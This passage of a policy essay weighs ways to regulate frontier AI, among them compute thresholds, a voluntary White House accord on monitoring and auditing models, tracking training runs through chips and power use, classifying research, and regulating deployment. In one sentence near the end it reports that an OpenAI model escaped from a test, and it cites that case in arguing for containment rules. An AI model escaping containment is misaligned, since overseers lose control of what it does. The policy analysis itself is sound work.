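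A training threshold answers much of this objection, because a startup that tunes a model for an insurance company will come nowhere near 10²⁶ operations. The objection is stronger for a company trying to reach the frontier, which would face the same tests as Anthropic with far fewer staff. A government could pay for a newcomer's first assessments. It should also not let established companies write the tests, since they have a stake in the outcome; *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow.

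Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks raised a simpler objection in September: companies that want to slow down don't need the government's permission. Some have slowed down on their own. According to Parekh, OpenAI has disclosed that it paused training its most capable models in September. But Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so each has a strong reason to resume when a rival does not stop. A law would remove that reason when the rival is American, but not when it is Chinese.

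### The White House commitments

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to Mascellino, the accord says companies should monitor the abilities and alignment of their frontier models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee are to check that these controls work.

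The accord therefore covers training, internal use and release, which is more than any of the American statutes does. But it creates no legal duties, and Trump described it as morally binding. It gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord does not cover foreign developers.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for a "nonbinding accord" (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026, quoting Semafor). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor on time, but it matters more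 whether the auditor can see unreleased models and publish what it finds.

### Observing a training run

A government that regulates training has to be able to notice a run that nobody reports. The largest runs are hard to hide. One of the data-centre chips Nvidia introduced in 2022 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, 50,000 of them would need

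10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days.

The chips would draw roughly 70 megawatts, including cooling, about as much as 50,000 American homes use. The seller knows who bought the chips, the electricity company knows where the power goes, and satellites can photograph the building.

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can see how many the developer uses, for how long, and how much data the chips exchange, without reading the data. Thousands of closely connected chips working steadily for weeks suggest training, whereas the load from serving customers rises and falls through the day. The difference is becoming less clear because newer training methods spend much of their time running the model on practice tasks. A developer can also split the work among several providers.

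In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any that trained powerful models. It had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. Since November 2026, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies. This requirement has a similar effect, because operators have to know who their customers are and how much computing power they rent.

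Those records would also help enforce a rule on training, but the chip rule depends on who the customer is. It could restrict a Chinese company that forecasts the weather, but it does not restrict an American company training a dangerous model in the United States.

Smuggled chips would not appear in these records. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the chip-control measures that Amodei supports. The act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Inspectors could use the locations to decide which buildings to ask about, though location alone would not show what a chip is computing.

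More efficient training is a harder problem. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Suppose this trend continues, and a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today turns out to be dangerous.

| Time from now | Operations needed for the same performance | Chips needed for a 58-day run | Thresholds that still cover it |
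|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 50,000 | EU, and California at the margin |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 18,000 | EU |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6,300 | EU |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 2,200 | None |

Within three years, training a model with the same ability would fall below both thresholds and fit in a much less conspicuous building. Distillation from a stronger model can shorten that time further. Lowering the thresholds every year would keep such a model covered, but it would also bring in many more developers, most of them working on ordinary products. A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find the companies that first reach a new ability, but it cannot keep that ability rare for long.

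### Making AI research secret

Thresholds would last longer if the methods that make training cheaper did not spread. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a system in which the government could classify AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. It compares chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

Physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding their own results before the US government had any system for keeping them secret. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it.

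The episode shows that keeping one result secret can delay a rival for years. But the delay depended on a German mistake, and Mark and Scher acknowledge that the basic science was already public. AI has far more researchers than nuclear physics had in 1940, and many of them work in China. Leading American companies already keep their best methods from competitors. Classification might stop employees from taking those methods to a new job, but otherwise it would mostly restrict researchers at universities and at companies that still publish, including those who study safety.

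The legal obstacles are also serious. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of privately produced research as a "classic prior restraint". The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper showing how to make training 20% cheaper would hardly meet that test, because other people would have to take many more steps before anyone was harmed. Academic research would probably receive the strongest protection, and commercial research perhaps somewhat less.

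They expect a licence to train, like a licence to release weights, to fare better if it has proper procedures. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The agency might still write its rules too slowly to keep up with the technology.

Mark and Scher consider both policies sound, but their analysis supports licensing much more strongly. A short, voluntary delay in publishing research while others fix a specific weakness, as with the recent cryptography findings, seems about the most secrecy a government could defend.

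### Regulating only deployment

Jeremy Howard, who helped develop the way today's language models learn, would regulate the running of AI systems, which he calls *deployment*, instead of training or the release of weights. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, written while the California legislature was considering SB 1047, Howard (2024) argues that weights are only a list of numbers and can do nothing until somebody runs them as part of a system.

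He adds that the original developer doesn't determine how later versions behave. Qwen 2, a Chinese model, repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and denied that detention camps for Uyghurs exist. After someone fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time, it gave very different answers on both subjects. A safety check on the original model would have revealed little about the fine-tuned version.

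Ostrowski also wants rules on deployment, but would make the user liable for an illegal application. Howard would instead regulate whoever runs the system, including a developer that runs it only internally. He also counts it as deployment when a company connects a model to outside systems during training.

Howard's version therefore deals with much of the danger inside AI companies. The OpenAI model that escaped from a test already counted as deployed under his definition, so a rule on internal deployment could have required better containment without making OpenAI get a licence to train it.

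His argument is weaker on theft. Plague bacteria in a freezer, like an undeployed model, do nothing until somebody takes them out, but the law still controls who may keep them. A rule on deployment gives an honest company a reason to be careful, but a thief who wants to attack somebody will ignore it. The company therefore has to protect the weights from the start of training, before anyone tries to steal them.

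That suggests imposing only light duties before training starts. A developer planning a run above the threshold would notify the regulator, show that it can protect the weights, and say when it will test partly trained versions. Most of the scrutiny would come before internal use, when testers have a model to examine. Mark and Scher describe a similar division for nuclear reactors, whose owners need separate permissions to build and to operate.

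Officials would still need the power to stop training, but only if the weights were insecure or tests of a partly trained version revealed a danger the company could not contain. A judge should review any such order within days, because a long stoppage could ruin a small developer while its larger rivals continue training.

A regulator can tell that the threshold is failing if companies often stop just below it, or if models below it match those above it in tests. If risk assessments don't lead any company to change or delay anything in two years, outside testers should repeat a sample of them to find out whether the models were really that safe.
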